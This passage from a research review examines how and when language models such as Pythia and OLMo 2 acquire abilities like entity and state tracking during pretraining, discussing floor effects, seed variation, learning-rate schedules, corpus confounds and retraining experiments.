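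This is a floor effect. When a test is too difficult, a checkpoint with most of what the task requires can score the same as an untrained network, so the curve stays flat and shows no onset. For OLMo 2 1B, "never" means only that lookup by category did not appear on this test within 4 trillion tokens. Averaging onsets over only the models that passed would leave out cases like this one and make the ability seem to emerge earlier than it does.

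A floor effect can also make one ability look like two that emerge in order. Suppose a model's ability to bind improves steadily from 5 billion to 500 billion training tokens. Its score might rise above chance at 20 billion tokens on an easy test and only at 400 billion on a hard one.

Interventions have the same problem, because they can succeed only if the model can express the new answer. At 5 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B almost never named one of the foods, and all three edits in Zhou's table scored 1.2%. At 17 billion, even the upper limit was only 0.7 points above a random direction. This experiment couldn't have detected use of the addresses before the model began to answer questions, so the ordinal vector's failure at these two checkpoints isn't evidence that the model didn't use them.

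Floor effects affect probabilities less than they affect counts of correct answers. On the prompts where OLMo 2 1B never preferred the right label, that label's average log-probability was 0.5 to 3.5 below the wrong label's, depending on the checkpoint. Those gaps could show whether the model was getting closer to solving the task.

Some abilities are already present at the first checkpoint tested, so the tests don't show when they began. For example, OLMo 2 1B could have learned to copy a repeated label at any point before step 10,000. Ai2's extra early checkpoints for that model could narrow this range.

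## Where things are now: tracking objects that move in a story

In the binding tests, every fact stays true to the end of the text, so a model only has to find the right one. In a story where things move, some statements stop being true. Suppose a story begins "The key is in the drawer" and the model has to complete the final sentence, "The key is in the". The difficulty depends on what happens in between.

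| Rest of the story | Where the key ends up | First place named with the key | Last place named with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna waters the plants. | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Anna moves the key to the box. Later she moves the key to the bag. | bag | drawer | bag |
| Anna moves the key to the box. Later she empties the box into the bag. | bag | drawer | box |

In the first two stories, a model can retrieve the answer from a single sentence. In the third, no sentence states that the key is in the bag, so the model has to infer this by combining the key's two moves. Only the third story requires the model to update a state, but much of the evidence on entity tracking comes from texts like the first two.

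### Early probes and their easy cases

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, probed BART and T5, two older models, for the state of objects in a text. In one of their datasets, each text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid, then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe predicted the contents of each beaker after each instruction and was right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 63% for always predicting the initial contents.

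They also took T5's hidden states for a text in which one beaker is drained, and replaced the part describing a second beaker with hidden states from a text in which the second beaker is drained. T5 then wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75% of the time, compared with at most 38% without the replacement.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, reanalysed the probe's results and found that most of the cases were easy. In 62.7% of them, the beaker still had its original contents. In another 24.9%, it had started with liquid and ended up empty, which can be predicted from an instruction like "drain the fourth beaker" alone. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, but only 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4%, where the answer depended on how the instructions combined with the starting contents. The intervention has a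 similar weakness, since it involved only drained beakers.

### The boxes task and the effect of code

Kim and Schuster designed a harder test. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to 12 operations, such as "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". The model has to complete a sentence like "Box 3 contains", naming every object in the box and nothing else. The model often needs more than one sentence from the text to answer correctly, because several operations may have affected the same box.

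GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, mostly repeated the initial contents, as did the smaller Flan-T5. GPT-3.5, which had also trained on code, was right more than a quarter of the time even after seven operations had affected a box. It did worse when some operations moved "the contents of Box 1" without naming the objects, as in the third key story, and its accuracy fell rapidly towards random guessing as the number of operations grew.

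OpenAI disclosed little about how the two models differed, so *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) tested the effect of code on open models. It compared base models with versions trained further on code. The table gives accuracy before and after the extra training, by the number of operations that affected the box. The last row is a baseline that chooses up to three objects at random from those mentioned with the box.

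| Base model → code model | No operations | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama 7B | 66% → 91% | 5% → 14% | 8% → 12% | 4% → 8% |
| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama 13B | 77% → 96% | 25% → 61% | 16% → 33% | 13% → 25% |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama 70B | 99% → 99% | 72% → 77% | 44% → 54% | 31% → 47% |
| DeepSeek 7B → DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 72% → 97% | 8% → 58% | 7% → 34% | 5% → 24% |
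| Gemma → CodeGemma | 96% → 91% | 46% → 54% | 14% → 22% | 9% → 14% |
| Random baseline | 41% | 18% | 13% | 12% |

Every code model did better than its base model on boxes that had changed, although Code Llama 7B was still below the baseline. Some of the gain may be unrelated to tracking, since DeepSeek also improved by 25 points on boxes that no operation had affected, where the model only has to copy the initial contents.

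Comparing the pairs also can't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. Code Llama was trained on 500 billion additional tokens and DeepSeek-Coder on 2 trillion, but Kim and colleagues had no model trained on the same amount of additional ordinary text. They found no consistent benefit from extra training on mathematics, though they note that one of the mathematics datasets was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data.

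### Short stories about moving objects

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, argue that the boxes task is closer to running a program than to reading. They generated short stories from templates instead. In each one, somebody tidies a room and puts everyday objects into a bag, box, basket or drawer. There are five levels of complexity:

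1. one object in one place
2. one object that moves between two places
3. two objects and three places
4. three objects and three places, with the moves interleaved
5. four objects and four places.

There are two tests. In the implicit test, the model is correct if it assigns a higher total log-probability to the right continuation of the story than to a wrong one. For example, after Emma moves a wallet from the bag to the box, the right continuation has her take it out of the box and put it in the bag, while the wrong one has her take it out of the bag and put it in the basket. In the explicit test, the model has to name the place by completing a sentence like "The wallet is in the".

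More complex stories are also longer, so a low score could just mean that the relevant sentence was too far back. To check for this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about objects introduced at different points in the same story. They also replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "pothlard" or improbable ones such as "cathedral" or "justice", so that a model could not rely on where objects are usually kept.

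Drożdż and Heilbron recruited 48 people to read stories from the first four levels. People had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. They chose between options in the implicit test and typed an answer in the explicit one. After Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a test, average accuracy was 79.3% on the implicit test and 75.3% on the explicit one. Between levels 1 and 4, accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on the implicit test and from 87% to 65% on the explicit one. An object's position in the story had no statistically significant effect.

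### Results for Pythia and OLMo 2

On the implicit test, Pythia's accuracy rose with every increase in size, from 53.5% at 70M, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 89.6% at 12B. OLMo 2 1B reached 88.5%, almost the same as a Pythia model 12 times its size. The OLMo model had trained on 13 times as many tokens, which may be the reason, although the families also differ in other ways. The drop in accuracy caused by complexity shrank as OLMo 2 models grew, from 18 percentage points at 1B to 7 at 13B.

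OLMo 2 32B was an exception and scored lower than the 13B model on the implicit test. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that changes to its training pipeline may be responsible, but they did not test this. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, however, the 32B model had the highest score of the OLMo 2 models on the explicit test, at 93.5% compared with 65.6% for the 13B model and 55.3% for the 1B.

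Instruction tuning raised explicit scores by up to 52.4 points but did not improve implicit ones, and the 1B model's implicit score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Drożdż and Heilbron conclude that instruction tuning helps models express an ability they already have. That fits most of the results, but the 1B model's drop shows that the implicit score does not measure only the underlying ability.

Using invented or improbable objects in the stories changed accuracy by no more than 3 points, even though the models assigned at least 10¹⁷ times lower probability to the stories with invented words. Associations between particular objects and places therefore can't explain the results.

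### Whether a 410M model tracks objects as well as people do

Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level tracking in Pythia-410M, but only on the implicit test. On the explicit test, base models scored at or below chance, and Pythia has no instruction-tuned version. This is weak evidence that base models can't track objects, because the prompt begins with three rules about how to answer, and base models are not trained to follow such rules. But the implicit test is also much easier, since the model only has to give one of two sentences a higher probability rather than name the place.

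Some wrong continuations can also be ruled out without tracking the object. In the published level 1 example, a photo goes into a bag, the only place the story mentions. The right continuation takes the photo out of the bag, while the wrong one takes it out of a drawer. A model that assigns higher probability to words already in the story would choose correctly. In the level 2 example, too, only the wrong continuation includes a new place. These two levels supply only 100 of the 550 trials, so this shortcut cannot explain a high overall score.

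A more serious limitation affects all five levels. In every published example, the last place an object goes into is named in the same sentence as the object or right after it. The rule "take the last place named with the object" therefore always gives the right answer, as it does in the second key story. No object in these examples has more than two successive locations, and none moves because its container does. Pythia-410M may have learned to find the latest statement about an object, but the test does not show that it can work out a location that no sentence states.

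The human scores also come from harder conditions, because people apparently answered from memory, while a model can use every earlier token. Kim and Schuster argued that a fair comparison would let people reread the text, and said they had no trouble with their own boxes task when they could reread it. In the new study, people got 11% to 13% of the level-1 questions wrong, although those stories involve only one object and one place. Some of these errors are probably lapses of attention.

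Drożdż and Heilbron scored the outputs of finished models. They compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run, so their results do not show when during training any ability to track objects develops. They also used no probes or interventions, so their results do not show that any model internally represents where objects are.

### How finished models find the answer

Some evidence suggests that large models don't keep such a record while they process a text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of boxes prompts such as "Box 1 contains the". In CodeLlama-13B, probes for whether an object was in the box named in the prompt were nearly 90% accurate (chance is about 50%). Probes for which of the seven boxes held an object, whichever box the prompt named, stayed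 below 30% (chance is about 12%). Both figures cover only objects that the text mentioned.

Tang and colleagues also found no sign that the model worked through the operations one at a time from layer to layer. It seems to collect the relevant information in parallel once the question identifies the box. To place a new object in a box, it uses positional information much like the order-of-mention addresses found in OLMo 2 7B. To remove an object, it uses a shortcut that leads to predictable errors. It marks the object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name it, whichever box the question is about.

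Models trained specifically on rearrangements of objects can learn other methods. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), they consistently learned one of two mechanisms for computing the final positions. Tang and colleagues suspect that their own models had little reason to learn such a mechanism because the text names every object that moves.

OLMo's performance also depends on how much the text leaves the model to work out. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) grades tasks by what happens to a variable in a computer program. In the easiest tasks, the variable gets a value once. At the next level, it can get a new value, so the latest assignment is the answer. In the hardest tasks, variables can take or swap each other's values. The open models tested, including two versions of the finished Olmo 3 7B, did well on the easiest level,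 did noticeably worse when values could change, and failed completely on the hardest. A test that uses only the easier levels could therefore make a model appear to learn state tracking early in training, even if it never learns the general skill.

### Moved objects at OLMo 2 and Pythia checkpoints

Two studies have tracked how models handle stories about moved objects over the course of training. Both used the false belief task, in which one character moves an object and the model has to predict where another character will look for it. For example, David puts the wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The correct answer is that David will look in the garage. If he saw Marta move it, the correct answer is the fridge, so the model only has to give the wine's current location.

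Both studies used the same 192 passages and compared the probabilities that models assigned to the two places. Each passage mentions both places twice, and the order of mentions varies across passages to cover every possibility, so a model that always picked the most recently mentioned place would do no better than chance. This is a better control than the one in Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, although the object still moves only once and the passage names its destination.

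Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 50 checkpoints at each of OLMo 2's four sizes. They report that accuracy on false beliefs rose above chance after 12.5% of the training tokens, or roughly 500 to 750 billion depending on the model. Accuracy on a test of grammar passed 80% after only 0.05%. (They call this 25 times longer, but their figures imply 250 times.)

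Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) come closest to this section's question in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. Besides the false belief task, they gave OLMo 2 13B passages that ended with sentences such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". Accuracy on the object's first and last locations generally improved earlier in pretraining than accuracy on false beliefs and reached a higher level. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on false beliefs throughout training, but that result doesn't show whether they could have reported the locations.

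This order makes sense, since predicting where David will look requires knowing the locations as well as what he saw. But other answers from the same model, OLMo 2 13B, don't fit a single coherent picture of the scene. It could name who moved the object, but not who had first put it down. When a passage ended with a sentence like "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the original place, even though Marta had moved the wine herself.

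The word "thinks" seems to lower accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues looked separately at passages in which the character saw the object move, so the right answer is its current location. At the end of pretraining, the 13B model was right on 90% of these when the last sentence said the character went to get the object, and on 19% when it said the character thought about where the object was. Rivière and colleagues found that accuracy with "thinks" dropped suddenly late in stage 1. A researcher who used only that wording might conclude that the model had lost track of objects, but it more likely learned that people write "thinks" when somebody is mistaken.

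### An experiment the checkpoints would allow

These two studies measured only behaviour during pretraining. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a probe for the location of moved objects at successive Pythia or OLMo checkpoints. The three key stories suggest how to design one.

A researcher could train a probe at each checkpoint on stories like the second, where the last place named with the key is correct, and test it on stories like the third, where that place is wrong. If the probe outputs "box" for the third story, the hidden state contains the last place named with the key. If it outputs "bag", the hidden state contains the result of both moves. A probe trained the same way at step 0 would provide a baseline.

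Tang and colleagues' results suggest probing after the question, because the models may not assemble the information before then. The middle layers would be the best to probe, because the last ones may contain little more than the output. Swapping hidden states between stories could be the intervention, and scoring probabilities would reduce floor effects.

Researchers could also test the code hypothesis on OLMo 3, because its midtraining mix includes code. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 21 checkpoints from OLMo 3's first stage and 12 from midtraining, and the same selection would work here. If the model improved on the third kind of story soon after midtraining began, that would be consistent with an effect of code. Because the rest of the mix changes at the same time, researchers would have to repeat the stage without code to attribute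 the improvement to it.

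## What one training run on one body of text cannot show

Suppose a probe for latitude first reaches its threshold in OLMo 2 7B after 40 billion tokens. It is tempting to conclude that models trained on web text learn where places are after about 40 billion tokens. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The curve correctly describes this run.
2. A run with another random seed would have the same timing.
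3. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is as good as a model trained on that much text and no more.
4. The timing comes from the amount of training, and not from the order of the text, the learning rate or a change in the mix.
5. Other models trained on web text behave in the same way.

### How well a curve describes its own run

Anyone can repeat a measurement on a released checkpoint. The main risks are in the measurement, such as an arbitrary threshold or a badly chosen baseline. Checkpoint series that join two runs or end in averaged weights, as some of OLMo's do, carry an additional risk.

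Repeating a training run might not give the same results. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni and colleagues reran short stretches of OLMo 2 1B and 7B training from the same weights, on the same text in the same order, and got different results each time. They attribute the differences to noise from splitting the work across many GPUs.

Their multiple-choice results show how much this matters for individual facts. They selected science and general-knowledge questions that a model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint and kept answering correctly for thousands of steps. The original run therefore got all of them right at that checkpoint, but reruns on identical text got only 89% to 90% right with the 1B model and 78% to 85% with the 7B.

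Conversely, the reruns were already right 12% to 21% of the time on questions that the original run got wrong at that checkpoint and right at the next one. One run therefore isn't enough to tell at which checkpoint a model learns a particular fact, even when the model and text stay the same. An average over thousands of places or facts should vary much less between runs, because the items a rerun learns earlier offset those it learns later.

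### Fifty runs of small Pythia models

A new random seed changes far more than GPU noise does. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the seed in *PolyPythias* by training Pythia models with nine new seeds at each of five sizes (14M, 31M, 70M, 160M and 410M). With the existing models, that makes 50 runs of 154 checkpoints each. The seed determines both the starting weights and how the documents are shuffled and packed into batches, so we can't tell which of these caused a difference between runs.

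The average curves were very similar across seeds. Accuracy on standard benchmarks improved most after step 1,000. Probes for seven language tasks, including parts of speech and sentiment, also began to improve around step 1,000. They improved quickly until about step 10,000 and then mostly levelled off, except in the smallest models.

These results support the claim that seeds make little difference, but only at a coarse resolution. For the benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues tested steps 1,000 and 3,000 and then every 10,000 steps after that. An ability that appeared at step 4,000 in one run and step 12,000 in another would first show up at step 13,000 in both. On four of the eight main benchmarks, no model did better than guessing, so those four can't show whether timing is stable.

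Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. The study measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of questions on which two runs gave the same answer and p_e is the share expected by chance. From step 10,000 onward, κ was about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, that means the two runs agreed on 62.5% of questions. In the same way, two models could have identical R² curves for latitude while locating different towns well.

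Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, were clear outliers. Their training loss spiked suddenly, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. To look for earlier signs of trouble, van der Wal and colleagues computed 14 statistics of each checkpoint's weights, such as their variance, and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five states. Ordinary runs passed through the states in a fixed order, while the two outliers returned to earlier ones.

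The steps at which runs changed state give a rough idea of how consistent the timing was:

| Size | First change of state | Last change of state |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 ± 700 | 108,000 ± 2,700 |
| 31M | 7,000 ± 700 | 104,000 ± 2,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 ± 600 | 94,000 ± 2,500 |
| 160M | 2,000 ± 0 | 100,000 ± 1,600 |
| 410M, without the outliers | 18,000 ± 22,600 | 114,000 ± 4,900 |

The timing of state changes hardly varied between seeds at the four smaller sizes, but at 410M the first change varied by more than 20,000 steps even without the outliers. These states describe the model's weights, not its abilities, so a late change of state need not mean that an ability appeared late. But 410M, the least consistent size, was also the largest in this study, and most of the evidence on world states comes from models with at least 1 billion parameters.

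None of the benchmarks or probes measured a world state. The closest was a named-entity probe, which predicted whether a word refers to a person, a place or one of 16 other categories, but not where the place is. Another probe linked pronouns and names that refer to the same thing, which is related to binding but involves no change of state.

Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, a doctoral thesis, followed five runs of Pythia-410M with a different kind of measure. Conklin scaled each hidden state to length 1, compared it with random reference points on the same sphere, and combined the similarities into a single distribution. The entropy of this distribution, H(Y), is high when the hidden states point in many different directions. One score, called regularity, measures how much knowing the token narrows the directions down:

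regularity = H(Y) − average over tokens of H(Y | token).

Early in training, the hidden states bunched together and then spread out as they came to reflect the token at each position. Then, over a much longer phase, they increasingly reflected the neighbouring tokens too. In five BERT runs, the hidden states also reflected single tokens first and context later, though the checkpoints are too widely spaced to show the earliest steps.

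This suggests that the overall course of training doesn't depend much on the seed. But Conklin plotted the average of the five runs with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely we know the average but not when each run changed. The scores also cover single tokens and groups of two or three, so they don't measure how the models represent places, years or the contents of a box.

Researchers could partly fill this gap without training new models by fitting a coordinate probe at every checkpoint of all ten Pythia-410M runs, which would show how much the onset varies between runs. The probe scores 0.55 on the finished Pythia-160M and 0.68 on the 1B model, so it should score high enough on the 410M model for researchers to date the onset. The same approach wouldn't work for binding, at least with the "entity: task" lists of Ravulapalli and Chadha, because their probe stayed near its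 baseline at 410M throughout training.

### Checkpoints and complete runs

A checkpoint taken 40 billion tokens into a longer run comes before most of the reduction in learning rate. *EvoLM* measures the effect of this by comparing complete runs with checkpoints from a 160-billion-token run. Qi and colleagues tested each model on six multiple-choice benchmarks, then fine-tuned it briefly on 100,000 mathematics examples and had it try each test problem 16 times.

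| Tokens | Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Easiest problems solved at least once in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | Complete run | 46.4% | 17.9% |
| 20 billion | Checkpoint | 46.1% | 11.4% |
| 40 billion | Complete run | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| 40 billion | Checkpoint | 49.1% | 9.4% |

On the multiple-choice tests, the checkpoints scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points below complete runs on the same number of tokens. Doubling the text in a complete run added about 3 points. At that rate, the checkpoints did about as well as complete runs on 18 and 37 billion tokens would have. Another seed might change a difference this small. On mathematics the gap was much larger, and the checkpoint at 40 billion tokens did worse than the complete run on 20 billion.

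A simplified model with one weight shows why lowering the learning rate helps. Let the loss be ½aw², which is lowest at w = 0. Each batch is a sample of the text, so the gradient includes random noise with variance σ². With a constant learning rate η, the weight keeps moving around 0 with a variance of about ησ²/(2a). This adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss, so halving the learning rate halves the excess. A language model is far more complicated, but it can also improve when its updates become smaller, even if the new text adds little.

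Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve after a short warm-up. Ignoring the warm-up and any minimum rate, the rate at step t of a run of T steps is

η_t = ½ η_max (1 + cos(πt/T)).

At step 19,000 of 143,000, after 40 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate is still about 96% of its peak. In a complete run on 40 billion tokens, the learning rate would have reached its lowest value by then.

This also makes it harder to compare suites after the same number of tokens. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia has finished training and its learning rate is at its lowest, while OLMo 2 7B is still early in stage 1. OLMo 2 could have the lower probe score then only because its updates are still large. If the pattern in EvoLM holds for probes, the onset measured in a long run is an upper limit on how much text a complete run would need.

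### Order of the text, learning rate and mix

Within a single run, the number of tokens, the learning rate and how often the model has seen each entity all change together, so a curve plotted against training steps can't separate their effects.

A falling learning rate can make a representation appear to settle. Van der Wal and colleagues measured the angle between probes fitted at successive checkpoints. The angle peaked around step 2,000, near the end of the warm-up, and fell to about 20 degrees by the end of training, roughly following the learning rate. Smaller updates change a model less, whatever the text contains, so some of this apparent stability comes from the learning-rate schedule.

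The learning rate may also affect when facts appear. In their 1-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, Gottesman and colleagues found that the share of facts newly learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps they examined, when the learning rate was lowest. They conclude that learning didn't follow the learning rate. But we would expect the same pattern if noisy updates had obscured facts the model had nearly learned, because those facts should appear when the updates become small.

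The order of the text probably matters less for common facts. Suppose a pair of entities co-occurs at random points in the text, ρ times per billion tokens on average, and the model needs k co-occurrences. The average onset is then k/ρ billion tokens, as in the threshold calculation for factual relations. Shuffling the text would make the onset vary with a standard deviation of √k/ρ billion tokens, which is 1/√k of the average. With the threshold of about 2,000 that Merullo and colleagues found for OLMo 7B, the standard deviation is only 2% of the average, or about 0.9 billion tokens for an average onset of 40 billion. It would be 7% if the co-occurrences came in documents with ten each, and 32% for a fact that the model could learn from ten separate co-occurrences.

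This calculation covers only the number of mentions. The order of the training text can also matter, because models partly forget earlier text and because a developer may use a different mix of text at the end of training, as in the stage where OLMo 2's associative current year jumped.

All Pythia sizes train on the same text in the same order, so text order can't explain differences between them. However, if the first 1,000 steps happen to include many documents about Europe, all eight sizes might learn European places early for that reason. We therefore can't treat the same onset in eight sizes as eight independent confirmations of it.

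### Why Pythia and OLMo do not isolate the corpus

Comparing Pythia with OLMo may not show whether a result depends on the training text. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) makes this comparison with three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B-0724 and OLMoE 1B-7B. The first two are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for any one token.

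Xu followed two types of attention heads through training: induction heads, which copy earlier text, and attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token, whatever the text.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion (first released checkpoint) |
| First checkpoint where half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
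| Growth in the share of sinks | gradual | from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion | gradual |

According to Xu, comparing Pythia with OLMo isolates the effect of the training corpus, because both are dense models of similar size, but Pythia was trained on the Pile and OLMo on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web pages. Comparing OLMo with OLMoE would isolate the effect of architecture, because both were supposedly trained on DCLM.

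The developers' papers contradict this description of the data. *OLMoE* (2024) reports that its model was trained on a mix of DCLM and parts of Dolma 1.7, and that Dolma 1.7 was the corpus for earlier OLMo models. OLMo 1B-0724 almost certainly trained on Dolma, since the release dates in the model names (July and September 2024) place it before OLMoE. DCLM is a fair label for the data behind OLMoE and OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 used the same pretraining data as OLMoE, with 3.7 trillion of the 3.9 trillion tokens coming from DCLM.

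The correction undermines both comparisons. OLMo and OLMoE differ in their text as well as their architecture, so we can't attribute the sudden growth of sinks in one and the gradual growth in the other to architecture alone. The difference in text may well matter, because Ai2's controlled comparison found that the newer mix gave clearly better results than Dolma 1.7 on three measures, especially MMLU. Even the name of the corpus doesn't fully describe the text, because developers also have to decide how much of each source to include, as *Dolma* (2024) explains.

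Pythia and this OLMo model differ in many other ways. Pythia 1B has 8 attention heads per layer and OLMo 1B has 16. They have different designs and tokenizers, and OLMo trained on ten times as many tokens. The study includes only one run of each. Xu acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the corpus and the architecture vary together, and that the findings describe these particular runs.

It is also uncertain when OLMo's induction heads formed. Xu reports that the finished model has three and that none dropped out during training, but also that the last of the three appeared only at the final checkpoint. That is hard to reconcile with the model having three induction heads at 23 billion tokens.

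A result is more informative when models that differ in so many ways agree on it. In all three models, there were three induction heads before half of the heads had become sinks. The heads that first did induction were also largely different from those that did it at the end, and the two groups shared only about a third of their combined members. Differences in text or design can't easily explain a pattern that all three models share. For the same reason, Liu, Sun and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 7B and Pythia-12B learn in a similar order is better evidence for a general order than the timing in either model is for a general timetable. But all these models are transformers trained mainly on English text to predict the next token, and the agreement may not extend to models built or trained differently.

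To isolate the effect of the corpus, researchers would need to train models on different corpora with the same architecture, tokenizer, learning-rate schedule and length of training, using several seeds for each corpus. The controlled experiments of Chan and colleagues come close to this, but their models have only 163 million parameters.

### Retraining on altered text

Researchers can test the role of the text with less compute by changing a small part of it and repeating only that part of the training. *Rewriting History* applies this method to facts that OLMo 2 had first learned at a given checkpoint, such as a country's capital. The researchers went back to the previous checkpoint, replaced the relevant documents in the batches that followed, and trained to the same point again. They also restored the state of the optimiser, the program that updates the weights, so that only the text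 would differ.

They tried three changes, with five reruns of each:

- They replaced documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as "France" and "Paris". This affected 0.5% to 4.7% of documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it remained 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer.
- They replaced every document that mentioned either one, which affected 17% to 44% of documents. The model then learned none of the selected facts, by the same baseline.
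- They moved documents with both names from the next batches into the current ones. The model then answered more of the facts correctly at the earlier checkpoint, though not all of them.

Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the documents had a specific effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with frequency, because the researchers changed the exposure themselves. The first result also shows that co-occurrences just before an onset don't fully explain it. The model may have learned part of the fact from earlier batches or by combining documents that each mention only one of the names.

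The second change is harder to interpret because it replaced so much of the text, up to 53% of the tokens in a stretch of training for the 7B model. Scores on other facts stayed steady, so general damage is unlikely, but we can't tell which of the removed documents mattered.

Each rerun of the 1B model covered 500 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, and each rerun of the 7B covered 150 steps, or about 0.6 billion. Either amount is less than 0.03% of the model's stage-1 training. The researchers also retrained the 1B model from scratch for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens, to get a checkpoint every 500 steps. By comparison, training Pythia-410M with nine new seeds took 2.7 trillion tokens in total.

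The same method could test whether a model needs text about France to locate French towns. A researcher could replace documents that mention those towns and fit the same coordinate probe before and after. Several reruns on unaltered text would show how much change to expect from GPU noise alone.

Retraining a model on altered text works best early in training. In OLMo 2 32B, the model's choices about which country is larger began to follow true area only after about 400 billion tokens. Removing the relevant text from the start would mean repeating all of that training, and changing only the last billion tokens would leave most of the model's exposure to that text in place.

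### A corpus with labelled mentions

Both retraining and exposure counts depend on finding the right documents, and searching for names is unreliable. Gottesman and colleagues therefore built a suite called LMEnt. They labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia using its hyperlinks, a program that matches names to database entries, and another that identifies what phrases like "the team" refer to. A researcher can then look up every training step in which an entity appeared. The models do not train on the labels.

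The LMEnt suite has 12 models and about 4,000 checkpoints. The models come in three sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, and were trained for one, two, four or six passes over 3.6 billion tokens. Despite the small corpus, they recall facts about as well as some larger models. On questions whose subject and answer often appear together in Wikipedia, the best LMEnt model answered 66% correctly, compared with 67% for Pythia-1.4B and 74% for OLMo 2 1B.

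With these labels, Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than views of the subject's Wikipedia page did. They also found that the timing of learning differed between types of fact. The 1-billion-parameter model learned the largest share of facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and of facts about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. These are correlations from one run. Researchers could use the labels to remove every mention of one entity, while keeping mentions of others with the same name, and then retrain the model.

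Labelling took five days on eight H100 GPUs. At that speed, labelling Pythia's 300 billion training tokens would take more than a year on the same GPUs, and labelling OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion would take about 15 years. For a large web corpus, researchers would probably have to label only a sample, or only the passages that might mention the entities they study. They would also have to work without hyperlinks, the most useful single source of labels.

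Wikipedia is also unusual training text. It has a separate article for each entity and tends to state facts directly, whereas a web crawl repeats popular facts thousands of times and contains many old or contradictory pages. The point in training when an LMEnt model learns a fact therefore doesn't establish when Pythia or OLMo learns it, although the relation between exposure and learning might carry over.

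### What the fixed design does well

Many of these limits come from a design that makes other questions much easier to answer. If Pythia-12B locates Lyon better than a smaller Pythia model at step 1,000, it has learned more from the same text. Researchers can also count exactly how often a fact had appeared in that text by a given step, which they could only guess for a closed model.

Fixed checkpoints also let researchers check each other's work. For example, Godey and colleagues got almost the same coordinate score for Pythia-2.8B as Barenholtz did. If each had trained their own model, a disagreement could have come from either the model or the probe.

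One run can also show that something is possible. OLMo 2 7B represented a fact's position in a list by 42 billion tokens of training, so a model does not always need a trillion tokens to do this. That would still be true if another seed took twice as long.
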